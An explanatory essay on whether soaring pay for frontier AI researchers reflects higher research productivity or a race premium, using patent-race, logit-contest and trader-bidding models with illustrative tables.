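# Does a race to advanced AI raise researcher pay without raising research productivity?

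## Two reasons why a lab might pay a researcher more

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, compete for a small pool of researchers. Since 2025, a few of these researchers have received pay offers larger than any seen before in science. There are two possible explanations, and both may be true. First, researchers may produce more than they used to, most plausibly because AI tools now do part of their work. A productivity premium is the part of a pay rise that reflects this extra output. Second, labs may value the same research more highly because they expect the first company to reach very capable AI to take most of the gains. A race premium is the part of pay that exists because a lab's position relative to its rivals is valuable.

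*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites the best-known offer, $250 million over four years, which Meta reportedly made to a single researcher. The technology site Ars Technica looked for comparable scientific and technical pay and found nothing close, according to PYMNTS's *AI Salaries Surpass Those of NBA Stars and A-Bomb Maker*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, earned $10,000 in 1943, or about $191,000 adjusted for inflation.

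Some careful work treats such pay partly as a gauge of how productive AI research has become. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how much of AI research AI systems now do. One metric covers the number of researchers at frontier labs and the spread of their performance, and the paper lists salaries as a possible proxy for performance, along with code commits and computing budgets. It suggests that a widening spread could mean AI tools have become powerful enough to separate the people who use them well from those who do not. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) offers a mechanism, arguing that AI lets an expert apply good judgement far more widely at little extra cost, so that a small advantage in judgement creates enormous value. Garicano's slides support this with studies of customer-support staff and entry-level workers,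 not with data on AI researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that individual contributions to research are hard to measure and that headcount can move with funding cycles or the labour market. They name no confounder for salaries in particular, though a race between employers would be an obvious one.

### What an employer is willing to pay

A baseball player's pay can rise while his work stays the same. Rohit Krishnan explains in Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* that a sports team estimates how a player will change its results, then how those results will change its income from tickets, sponsors and merchandise. Suppose a pitcher would bring a team three extra wins a season, and each win earns the team $2 million. Those three wins are his marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from adding one more worker. They are worth $6 million, which is the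 team's willingness to pay, the most it could offer him without losing money.

Suppose a new television contract doubles the income from each win. The club's ceiling on the pitcher's pay rises to $12 million, though he throws no better than before. Whether his pay also rises depends on the supply of pitchers. If clubs could easily find more pitchers of his standard, they would hire them and pay would hardly change. But such pitchers are few and take years to train, so supply is inelastic, meaning it grows little when pay rises. Most of the new money therefore goes into higher wages rather than more hiring.

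The most a lab is willing to pay is only a ceiling, and the wage usually settles somewhere between that ceiling and the researcher's next-best offer. Krishnan points out that baseball salaries climbed steeply once players won free agency in the 1970s. The players were no better than before, but more clubs could bid for them.

The supply of people who can build frontier models looks similarly tight. 이, in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, reports one recruiter's estimate that only 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can both develop and ship a foundation model, the large, general-purpose kind that chatbots run on. The estimate is a guess, but the report gives a good reason why the number cannot grow fast. Much of the skill is knowing which data a team threw away and which experiments failed, and papers and code do not fully convey this.

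### A lab's bid

For an AI lab, the counterpart of a win is a month of lead. Lead is the number of months by which one lab would reach a given level of capability before a rival. The most that a lab would bid for a researcher is then roughly:

bid ≈ (months of lead the researcher adds × value of one month of lead) + loss avoided if a rival would otherwise hire that person

The months added are the researcher's marginal product, which is different from talent. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A star draws insights from three of the ten. A very good researcher draws insights from two, and a second very good researcher finds the same two. The star is only 50% better, but if the lab already has one very good researcher, another adds nothing and the star adds one more insight.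 Small differences in skill can therefore lead to large differences in pay, provided that one person's work reaches a big market and that hiring more researchers cannot make up for lower quality. Garicano gives the same two conditions, which go back to the economist Sherwin Rosen.

AI tools can increase the number of months by which a researcher brings forward the lab's arrival at advanced AI. If good tools let a researcher run and interpret twice as many useful experiments, that number may double. Belief in a winner-take-all race raises the value of each month, as the television contract raised the value of a win. It also raises the loss that a lab avoids by keeping a researcher away from a competitor. The money that a lab pays to avoid this loss is the defence premium, one part of the race premium.

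Reports of "garden leave", in which a lab keeps paying a departing scientist who stays out of the industry for a time, show the defence premium almost in isolation. Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* mentions elite AI scientists who reportedly received high pay for a year of doing nothing, on terms that kept them from joining a rival. They added nothing to their employer's lead during that year, so any benefit to the employer came from keeping their knowledge and labour away from competitors.

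宁明亮Seerning (2026), in the Chinese opinion column *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, would extend this reading to very high pay in general, arguing that employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On this view, researchers need ability to be considered, but the premium is attached to the position they fill, and employers will reprice it when the race ends or the bottleneck moves elsewhere. The recruiters in the same column give an explanation closer to ordinary productivity. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, so a person who spares the lab one failed run may save it more than a year's pay. On their account, pay could also be high without better AI tools or a race, because the same good decision saves more money as computing budgets grow.

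The terms of the bid are also not fully separate. If AI tools make a researcher twice as useful to a lab and to its rivals, the loss avoided grows along with the months added. A race multiplies whatever a researcher adds, so it raises pay most for people who already add a lot. Chan and colleagues would read that same pattern as a possible sign of useful AI tools.

### Takeoff, lead and prize

A belief about the future can greatly change the value of a month, because many people in the industry expect a takeoff, a sharp speed-up in progress once AI does much of the research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the usual sequence. A lab builds an AI system that matches its top researchers, runs millions of copies, and uses what they discover to train a better generation of AI researchers, which then repeats the process.

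Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this. The takeoff period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, a lab at full speed needs 18 months to get through this period, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The lab spends about 15 months on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second. A three-month lag hardly matters in ordinary times, but here it would leave a rival on the same path only halfway up the scale when the leader finished.

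Whether it also becomes a wide gap in money depends on the prize, which is the extra value the winner gets beyond what every surviving lab keeps. Gan describes the link between lead and prize with a single number, the contest sensitivity κ. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against any one rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the winner is random and speed doesn't help. If κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost surely wins. In between, arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize, for instance because customers can still switch to a later model.

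A decisive lead is one large enough to settle who wins. How long that is depends heavily on κ. At Gan's baseline of 0.075 a month, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three were level. A year's lead would therefore be a large advantage but not a decisive one. Gan chose this baseline so that the model's labs would put half of their computing power into research, as the scenario assumes; he did not measure it. A lab whose leaders believe κ is much higher would see a lead of a few weeks as decisive and would bid accordingly.

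According to Epoch AI, automating huge swathes of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the lab that wins the race. It infers that anything that improves a lab's chances even a little might be worth a lot. Even if the prize were a one-time $10 trillion, an extra chance of one in a hundred thousand would be worth $100 million. Epoch AI does not estimate how much of actual pay this accounts for, and it says it is unsure what exactly the labs are racing toward.

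A lab that makes such a bid is partly paying for a better position relative to its rivals, which not every lab can gain at once. In Gan's model, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins, so no lab's odds would change if every lab arrived a month earlier. Three labs that each hire an equally good researcher may all finish sooner, but none gains on the others. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to execute a trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Pay in such a contest can be much higher than the value of the research to anyone outside it.

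### Automation that exists and automation that labs expect

The two explanations are easy to confuse because both involve AI that does research. Existing automation changes how much a researcher adds now. If a lab expects automation in two years, it may bid more for researchers this year because it expects a larger prize, even though this year's experiments are unaffected.

Such expectations are common at labs. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance at 60 percent or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor, with no humans involved, by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). A lab that shares this view has reason to pay heavily for people who can help it get there before its rivals. But it also has reason to offer less on long contracts, because AI could replace the researcher by the end of 2028.

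In the summer of 2025, Meta bid high for researchers and had high expectations of AI, though AI could do only part of the researchers' work. Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, quotes a memo in which Mark Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans, was "coming into sight". Kopytoff adds that AI could not yet do all the work of developing itself. This timing fits a race premium, but it does not rule out a productivity premium, because software engineers were already using AI to write code, and tools that fall well short of replacing a researcher can still make one more productive.

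The expectation of automation can be enough to raise pay, as it has been in other occupations. Fortune (2024) reports on economists who found that in occupations people believed would soon vanish, workers began to leave and pay rose for those who stayed. There, the expectation reduced the supply of workers, whereas in AI research it would mainly raise demand for them.

The effect of existing automation on pay also varies. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI first makes people more productive and leaves them the steps that limit overall progress. Once AI can do those steps too, an extra person adds little.

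In a hypothetical example of how this affects pay as a signal, a researcher adds a tenth of a month to the lead of a lab that values each month of lead at $50 million.

| Case | Months of lead added | Value of a month | Loss avoided | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | $50 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| AI tools double what a researcher adds | 0.2 | $50 million | $2 million | $12 million |
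| The lab comes to believe in a winner-take-all race | 0.1 | $100 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| AI tools double what a researcher adds while the race cools | 0.2 | $25 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| AI takes over half of what a researcher adds while the race heats up | 0.05 | $100 million | $1 million | $6 million |

An outsider who sees pay double cannot tell whether the cause is better tools or a new belief about the race. If the cause is the belief but the outsider credits the tools, they will conclude that research has become twice as productive when nothing in the laboratory has changed. A government might then rush out rules for an acceleration that has not begun. The opposite mistake, missing a real change, is at least as serious. In the last two cases, AI changes what researchers contribute while pay stays the same, so anyone who waits for pay to change would miss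 it.

Mistaking higher pay for higher productivity can also distort forecasts of AI takeoff. Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc. If their work were a hundred times better, an AI system that could imitate a top researcher might speed up progress far more than one that imitated an average researcher. But if the pay gap comes mostly from the size of the market and the intensity of the race, the difference in quality could be much smaller, and so could the gain from imitating the best.

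## What contest models say a small lead is worth

To decide how much to bid for a researcher, a lab needs some idea of what one more month of lead is worth. Economists have studied similar questions since the late 1970s, when they began to model patent races, in which several firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery earns much more than any firm that makes it later.

### Patent races

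In the earliest models, no firm could gain a lead. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in work from 1980, assumed that a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of making the discovery. A firm that has done research for five years is therefore no closer than one that has just started, and every firm keeps competing until one makes the discovery by chance.

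In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race. They let firms accumulate experience, which changes the outcome. Suppose a patent is worth enough to repay one firm's research but not two firms', the work loses money until a firm has built up experience, and one firm starts a day before the other. If both carry on, the early firm is the first to reach the point where it expects to break even against a competing rival. From then on it will never quit, so the later firm, which still expects a loss, must. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm quits at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery was almost as good as the leader's.

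A tiny head start can be worth the whole market, but only if the follower has no way to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it could. Research may come in stages, and the follower may finish the first stage early by luck. Or the leader may learn of the follower's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up unseen. In these cases, firms can compete hard while they are close, and the follower gives up once the gap is large.

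Other models let firms choose how hard to work at each point in the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that both efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower draws level. A small advance makes either firm the favourite when they are level but doesn't change the likely winner when one is far ahead, so neither firm has much reason to work harder when the gap is large.

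People in laboratory races behave only partly as the theory predicts. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model and found that leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Results in another experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, were closer to the theory, with average effort highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

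### Gan's contest over arrival dates

Patent-race theory suggests that labs should bid most when they are level, but it does not put a price on a month. Gan's model makes this possible. Lab n completes the takeoff at date T_n, and its chance of winning the prize is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / [e^(−κT_1) + e^(−κT_2) + … + e^(−κT_N)]

Economists call this a logit contest. It works like a lottery in which each month a lab arrives earlier multiplies its tickets by e^κ. With Gan's fitted κ of 0.075 a month, a lab one month ahead of a rival holds about 8 percent more tickets. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other holds 2.46 tickets for each rival's one, so its chance of winning is 2.46 out of 4.46, or 55 percent.

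Besides competing for the prize, each surviving lab in the model keeps an ordinary business worth a third as much. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the prize and every lab's business. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, weighing earlier arrival against greater danger. Gan expresses this choice as a hurdle, the cut in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Hazard is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff.

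For three racing labs, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. A lab that arrives a month sooner gains 0.25 percent from getting its money earlier, and its better odds of winning the prize raise the expected value of its stake by 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But each lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own delay removes a third as much hazard as a delay by all three. It therefore requires a cut three times as large, or about 8.3 percent. Of these percentage points, 7.5 come from the contest, 0.25 from impatience, and 0.5 from each lab counting only its own share of the hazard.

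In the model, the share of computing power that labs put into research depends strongly on κ. With no contest, the share would be 0.33 percent and the takeoff would take 55 months. The share rises to 8 percent at half the fitted κ and to 50 percent at the fitted value, where the takeoff takes 18 months. At twice the fitted value, the share reaches 95 percent, the most the model allows.

### The value of one more month

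The same formula can give the value of a month in money. Suppose a lab brings its own arrival forward while its rivals' dates stay put. Its tickets grow at the rate κ, which by itself would raise its chance of winning by κp. But the total number of tickets grows too, at the rate κp, because the lab holds a share p of them. This takes back κp². The lab's chance therefore rises by κp − κp², or κp(1−p), and

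value of one more month of lead ≈ κ × p × (1 − p) × prize

If three labs are tied, each has a probability p = 1/3 of winning, so p(1−p) is 2/9. At κ = 0.075, one more month of lead adds 1.67 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. With an illustrative prize of $1 trillion, that gain is worth about $16.7 billion.

If the labs believe that κ is ten times as high, a lab three months ahead of two level rivals would expect to win 83 percent of the time, which is close to a decisive lead. The value of a month to each of three level labs also rises tenfold, to $167 billion. The pattern is quite different for labs that are not level, as the table shows for a leader and two level followers.

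| Position | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.15 | κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three level labs | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion | $167 billion |
| Leader, 3 months ahead | $17.8 billion | $37.0 billion | $108 billion |
| Each follower, 3 months behind | $16.0 billion | $30.3 billion | $60 billion |
| Leader, 12 months ahead | $18.6 billion | $28.0 billion | $0.19 billion |
| Each follower, 12 months behind | $13.0 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.09 billion |

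At the lowest κ, a lab's place in the race makes little difference to its chance of winning. At the highest, a lab that is 12 months ahead already has a 99.98 percent chance, so another month adds almost nothing. Each follower has about one chance in 8,000, and gaining a month would still leave it with almost no chance. A more decisive contest therefore raises the race premium when labs are close, but removes it when one lab is almost certain to win.

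For a lab a year ahead, the value of another month peaks when κ is about twice Gan's figure and declines as κ rises further. This makes falling bids hard to interpret. The lab might be cutting its offers because it now thinks being first matters less, or because it now thinks being first matters enormously and that it has already won.

The formula gives the rate of gain at a lab's present position, so it is only approximate for a whole month when κ is high. At κ = 0.75, a full month is worth about $181 billion to a lab that starts level with its rivals. With four level labs at κ = 0.075, a month is worth $14.1 billion to each, which is less than with three labs, but the total across labs is higher, at $56 billion compared with $50 billion.

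All these amounts assume that the winner survives to collect the prize. In Gan's main scenario, the labs have a 25 percent chance of getting through the takeoff without a catastrophe, and the prize is 18 months away. Adjusting for the risk and the delay reduces the $16.7 billion to about $4 billion. A single researcher's potential earnings from this also depend on what fraction of a month they add to a lab's lead and who else would hire them.

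### How a takeoff stretches a lead

Research in Gan's model speeds up because installed computing power doubles every six months and because AI becomes a better research tool, so that the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The second half of the capability range therefore takes only about three of the 18 months.

His equations also describe a rival that follows the same path three months behind. Six months into the takeoff, the leader has covered about 10 percent of the capability range and the rival about 4 percent. At 12 months, they have covered 29 and 18 percent. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability has grown from 6 percentage points to 51. A rival one month behind would still have a quarter of the range left to cover.

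The contest formula uses the lead in months, not the gap in capability. A three-month lead gives the same odds whether the takeoff lasts nine months or 36, unless κ changes with it. In one set of checks, Gan varies the length of the takeoff but keeps κ fixed, because he takes it to describe how the market rewards a head start. Someone who expects the gap in capability to decide the winner would choose a higher κ for a faster takeoff. How much higher is a matter of judgement, because the model doesn't describe how a better system leads to a larger share of the prize.

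### Where the value of κ comes from

Gan's κ is fitted to an assumed research share, not measured, so its value depends on his set-up. Some changes to the set-up hardly affect it. κ would be 0.061 if the labs raced at 25 percent, 0.082 if they raced at 75 percent, and 0.096 with a 36-month takeoff.

The assumed chance of catastrophe matters far more. Gan's main scenario puts it at 75 percent for full-speed development, a risk that a lab would accept only with a strong incentive from the prize. His figures for another case, with a 25 percent chance, imply a κ of roughly 0.01. This lowers the value of a month's lead among three evenly matched labs from $16.7 billion to a little over $2 billion, although customers and the market are the same in both cases. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no κ fits, because labs would race past 50 percent even without a contest.

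The fit therefore uses the risk labs would run to estimate how much they must want to win. If lab leaders think the risk is much smaller, they can race just as hard without believing that a short lead is decisive. Many AI researchers do put the risk lower. Surveys that Gan cites report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although respondents were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff.

The 50 percent target also leaves the size of the prize ambiguous, because it fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's total value. A prize half as large with twice the κ would produce the same race. This doesn't matter for level labs, since the value of a month depends on the same product. But for a lab that is 12 months ahead, another month would be worth $14 billion with the smaller prize and higher κ, compared with $18.6 billion in the table.

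The model also has no researchers. Each lab chooses only how much of its computing power goes to capability research, with a fixed 5 percent going to safety work and the rest to customers. Moving one more percentage point into research brings arrival forward by 0.11 months, which would be worth about $1.9 billion to a level lab at the fitted κ. But returns diminish. Halving research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. These results don't measure how much progress would slow if a particular scientist left.

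Each lab also keeps one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot give up when it falls behind or relax when it pulls ahead, as firms do in the patent-race models. The table's figures for uneven races therefore show what a month would be worth at given positions, not how labs would behave once they got there.

### Whether a lead will become decisive

The choice between a κ of 0.075 and one of 0.75 depends largely on whether a lead of a few months will last and whether it will matter. In recent years the lead among AI models has changed hands often, and rivals have tended to catch up within months. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why coming second can be an advantage. A follower can build on the front-runner's research, knows more about what customers want and faces less uncertainty about regulation.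 The race may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead rather than to win a single prize. A month of lead would then be worth roughly the extra profit from having the best model for a month.

Theft could also close a gap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI companies cannot at present stop a determined government from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A thief able to run and improve the model could then catch up, however large the leader's head start. The argument is about governments seeking a military advantage, and it is weaker for companies, which could hardly sell a stolen model openly. Knowledge also spreads legally, and Gan works out the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would not make speed any more valuable.

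Catch-up can shrink the premium even when κ is high. Suppose followers close half of any gap every six months. A month of lead gained two years before the finish would then shrink to a sixteenth of a month by the finish. At κ = 0.075, it would be worth about $1 billion to a level lab instead of $16.7 billion. On this assumption, a lab should pay far more for the same researcher shortly before the finish than two years earlier.

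The argument for decisive leads is that rivals have caught up while progress was comparatively slow, so the past may be a poor guide. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would probably widen the gaps between companies, and that a company far enough ahead might use its position to undermine the others, but they regard the idea of a definite endpoint as speculative. Some models assume such an endpoint, so their results cannot count as evidence for it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the second company to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, can expect a market share close to zero.

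Pay depends more on what labs believe a lead is worth than on whether they are right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key uncertainty, and warns that the worry alone could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. The same worry could drive them to overbid for staff.

Frequent changes in which lab leads do not show whether κ is low or high. They could occur because κ is low, or because κ is high but no lab has yet reached the stage at which the prize is decided. They may even raise bids, because followers have a reason to stay in the race as long as they can overtake. Labs that keep overtaking one another also stay close to level, where gaining a month is worth most if κ is high.

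### Disaster risk and the wish to race

A month of lead is less attractive if gaining it makes a disaster more likely. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in profit from further progress exceeds the hazard it creates. In one example, the firms divide the market through a logit contest much like Gan's. When they are level, this gain is β + γ/2, where β is the value of the better technology itself and γ measures how strongly market share responds to a lead.

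When β is 0.3, γ is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows steadily, the two firms can push the frontier as far as 3.5 units of progress. Without rivalry (γ = 0), they stop at 1.0. Under rivalry, doubling the starting hazard lowers the limit to 1.7, and quadrupling it keeps the firms from starting at all. As in the table above, the incentive to race weakens once one firm is far ahead, because that firm already has most of the market and has little more to gain.

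In that model, a firm that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up as they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does. If it is high, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while. At intermediate levels of danger, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can be stable.

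In the middle case, a small difference in payoff can keep a race going. In a worked example, both firms would be better off if they held back together. But a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down alone while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. Secrecy makes restraint even harder, because a firm can build a larger hidden lead before its rival reacts. At some levels of danger, mutual restraint lasts only if each firm's progress becomes visible quickly enough.

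Firms in two industries with the same technology and the same danger could value a month of lead very differently. The month keeps its value if both firms expect a race, but if they expect restraint, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety knowledge will wait for its rival to catch up, so firms have much less reason to pay for a lead. A binding speed limit for every lab could similarly reduce the value of a lead.

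A lead can also be valuable because it lets a developer take more precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each developer trades safety for speed. When developers know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay in front. Suppose it regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. With a capability advantage of 0.1, it can take precautions that give a 25 percent chance of avoiding disaster. An advantage of 0.2 raises this to 50 percent, and with 0.4 or more it can be completely safe. Such a leader would still pay for researchers who widened its lead even when it was certain to win, whereas Gan's contest would put almost no value on another month's lead in that case.

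## What bidding models say about hiring from rivals

A month of lead may be worth $16.7 billion to each of three evenly matched labs, but no single researcher adds a whole month. A lab's bid for a researcher should depend on the fraction of a month they would add and where they would otherwise work.

### One more researcher

This illustration, which is not an estimate for any real lab, assumes that three labs are level in an 18-month race and that each has 1,000 equally able researchers. It also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of staff, so quadrupling the staff doubles the speed. One more researcher then makes a lab about 0.05 percent faster, which saves 0.009 months, or between six and seven hours, over the race. With a $1 trillion prize and Gan's κ of 0.075, those hours are worth about $150 million.

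That $150 million is the value of a researcher whom no rival would have employed. If the lab hires the researcher from one of its two rivals, it also delays that rival by 0.009 months. A month's delay at one rival raises the lab's chance of winning by κ times the lab's own chance times the rival's. For three evenly matched labs, this is half the gain from speeding up by a month. Slowing the rival therefore adds $75 million, and the lab could bid up to $225 million.

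With N level labs, each has a chance of 1/N. A month of its own progress adds κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) to a lab's chance, while a month's delay at one rival adds κ × (1/N) × (1/N). Dividing the second amount by the first gives

gain from slowing one rival = gain from own speed-up ÷ (N − 1)

When one lab's chance of winning rises, the other N − 1 labs' combined chance falls by the same amount. If those labs are evenly matched, each loses an equal share.

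| Level labs | Gain from own speed-up | Gain from slowing the rival | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $169 million | $169 million | $338 million |
| 3 | $150 million | $75 million | $225 million |
| 4 | $127 million | $42 million | $169 million |
| 5 | $108 million | $27 million | $135 million |
| 10 | $61 million | $7 million | $68 million |

When a researcher moves between two of the three labs, the labs as a group gain nothing. The hiring lab gains $225 million and the old employer loses the same amount. The third lab loses $75 million because one rival speeds up, and gets it back because the other slows down.

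The old employer would therefore also pay up to $225 million to keep the researcher, and the two labs could bid each other up to almost that amount. The winning bidder would then pay almost $225 million for someone whose own work is worth $150 million to it. All of this pay is race premium, since it would vanish if speed did not affect which lab wins the race, and the part above $150 million is the defence premium, which could reach almost $75 million.

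### How far the sum can move

Small changes to the set-up have large effects on these amounts. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time and the three labs stay level.

| Assumption changed | Months saved | Gain from own speed-up | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | $150 million | $225 million |
| Each lab has 3,000 researchers | 0.003 | $50 million | $75 million |
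| Doubling staff raises speed by 7 percent instead of 41 | 0.0018 | $30 million | $45 million |
| The prize is $100 billion | 0.009 | $15 million | $23 million |
| κ is 0.01 | 0.009 | $20 million | $30 million |
| κ is 0.75 | 0.009 | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Labs allow for catastrophe and delay | 0.009 | $36 million | $54 million |
| The researcher does the work of ten | 0.09 | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion |

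Larger staffs, weaker returns to staff, the smaller prize and the lower κ together reduce the highest bid to about $200,000. A researcher who does the work of ten, in a contest with a κ of 0.75, would justify a bid of $22.5 billion. These figures are so far apart that the calculation gives very little guidance on what researchers ought to earn. But the defence premium is a third of the highest bid in every row, because that share depends only on the number of level labs.

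The shakiest assumption is probably how much staff affect the speed of research. Gan takes the square root of computing power but makes no similar adjustment for people. Epoch AI mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search the same stock of ideas independently, so the value of adding one more person of the same quality falls exponentially. Growing computing power also partly makes up for slower research. In Gan's equations, research that is 0.05 percent faster throughout ends only 0.0056 months sooner. This effect of computing power alone would cut the $150 million to about $93 million.

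Actual pay gives a rough check on the model. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn around a million dollars a year, far below the $225 million ceiling. Paying all 1,000 of its researchers that much would cost a lab $225 billion, about two-thirds of the $333 billion it could expect from the prize. Perhaps the labs expect a much smaller prize or a lower κ. Or perhaps they can replace most of their researchers fairly easily, in which case bidding stops far below the ceiling.

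The example also treats a researcher purely as labour, which one lab loses and another gains. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. The old employer still has that knowledge after they leave. Suppose that knowledge would save a rival a tenth of a month. The rival then gains another $1.67 billion by hiring the researcher, and the old employer loses another $833 million. The rival can bid about $1.9 billion against the employer's $1.1 billion, even though the labs are level in the race and the researcher would work equally well at either. Money alone may not keep such a researcher, so a lab has reason to use contracts that restrict moves to rivals.

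### A model of traders' pay

Wall Street firms bid for traders in a similar way. *Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) offers a model in which traders earn more than they bring in for their employer. The 2012 draft starts with N firms and a fixed supply of experts who can value hard-to-price securities.

The firms meet in random pairs to trade. One owns a security that is worth more to the other, so a sale creates a gain for the two to divide. The buyer makes a single offer. If the seller has good experts, they may recognise that the security is valuable and turn down a low price, so the buyer offers more to avoid a refusal. The experts move money from the buyer to the seller without adding to the total gain. If σ is the difference between the security's high and low values, one unit of expertise earns its employer σ/2 on average, since a firm is the seller half the time.

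If a firm does not hire an expert, one of the other N − 1 firms does and becomes a tougher seller to compete against. The first firm has a 1 in N − 1 chance of facing that rival, so its expected loss is σ/2 divided by N − 1.

Now suppose that the wage is σ/2, exactly what an expert earns for the employer. Every firm would still gain by offering slightly more, because the extra expert would stop working against it. Bidding ends only when

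wage = σ/2 × N/(N − 1)

Firms hire the experts at this wage only because a competitor would otherwise hire them. In an example Glode gave to Knowledge at Wharton, a business publication of the University of Pennsylvania, a trader would earn a firm $5 million, or cost it $5 million if a counterparty made the hire, so the firm is willing to pay $10 million. That figure assumes two firms. The formula gives $7.5 million with three firms and $5.5 million with 11.

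More employers can therefore mean lower pay, but only once experts are scarce. In the model, each firm wants a limited number of experts, because a buyer who faces too much expertise makes only a low offer and some sales fall through. If the limit is 100 experts per firm and there are 300 experts, up to three firms can hire as many as they want, and the experts get no more than their next-best job pays. A fourth firm creates a shortage, and pay jumps to $6.7 million. A fifth lowers it to $6.25 million, and pay approaches $5 million as more firms enter.

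The factor N/(N − 1) is the same one that raised $150 million to $225 million, because traders and racing labs both compete over a fixed sum. But pay would fall faster with the number of labs than with the number of trading firms, because a lab also gains less from its own speed when it has more rivals, whereas an extra trader earns σ/2 however many firms there are.

Glode and Lowery suggest in passing that their reasoning could apply to patent races, in which a few technology companies compete for the most gifted scientists, but they do not model this case. The reasoning applies only if there are few employers, few people have the needed skills, and one firm's success is another's failure. AI research meets the last condition only in part, because discoveries leak and published results help everyone.

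### When colleagues earn the premium too

In the 2012 draft, some experts do work that helps other firms, such as designing securities that spread risk better. A firm has less reason to lure a designer away from a rival, since it already gets some of the benefit of the designer's work there. If contracts tie people to one kind of work, designers can earn less than they bring in, while equally skilled traders earn the defence premium.

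The pay difference between designers and traders disappears if firms can move people between jobs. When a rival poaches a designer, the firm moves a trader into the vacant post and ends up one trader short. Losing a designer then harms the firm as much as losing a trader, so firms bid equally hard to keep both, and both earn the trader's wage. The allocation of work is the same as before, but the total wage bill is much higher.

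At an AI lab, the closest match to a designer might be a scientist who publishes all their work or studies safety problems in ways every lab can use. If that scientist could take over a colleague's work on the next model, the lab would have reason to pay them the race premium too. A rival would be less interested in a scientist who couldn't do that work. High pay for people whose work threatens no competitor therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the race.

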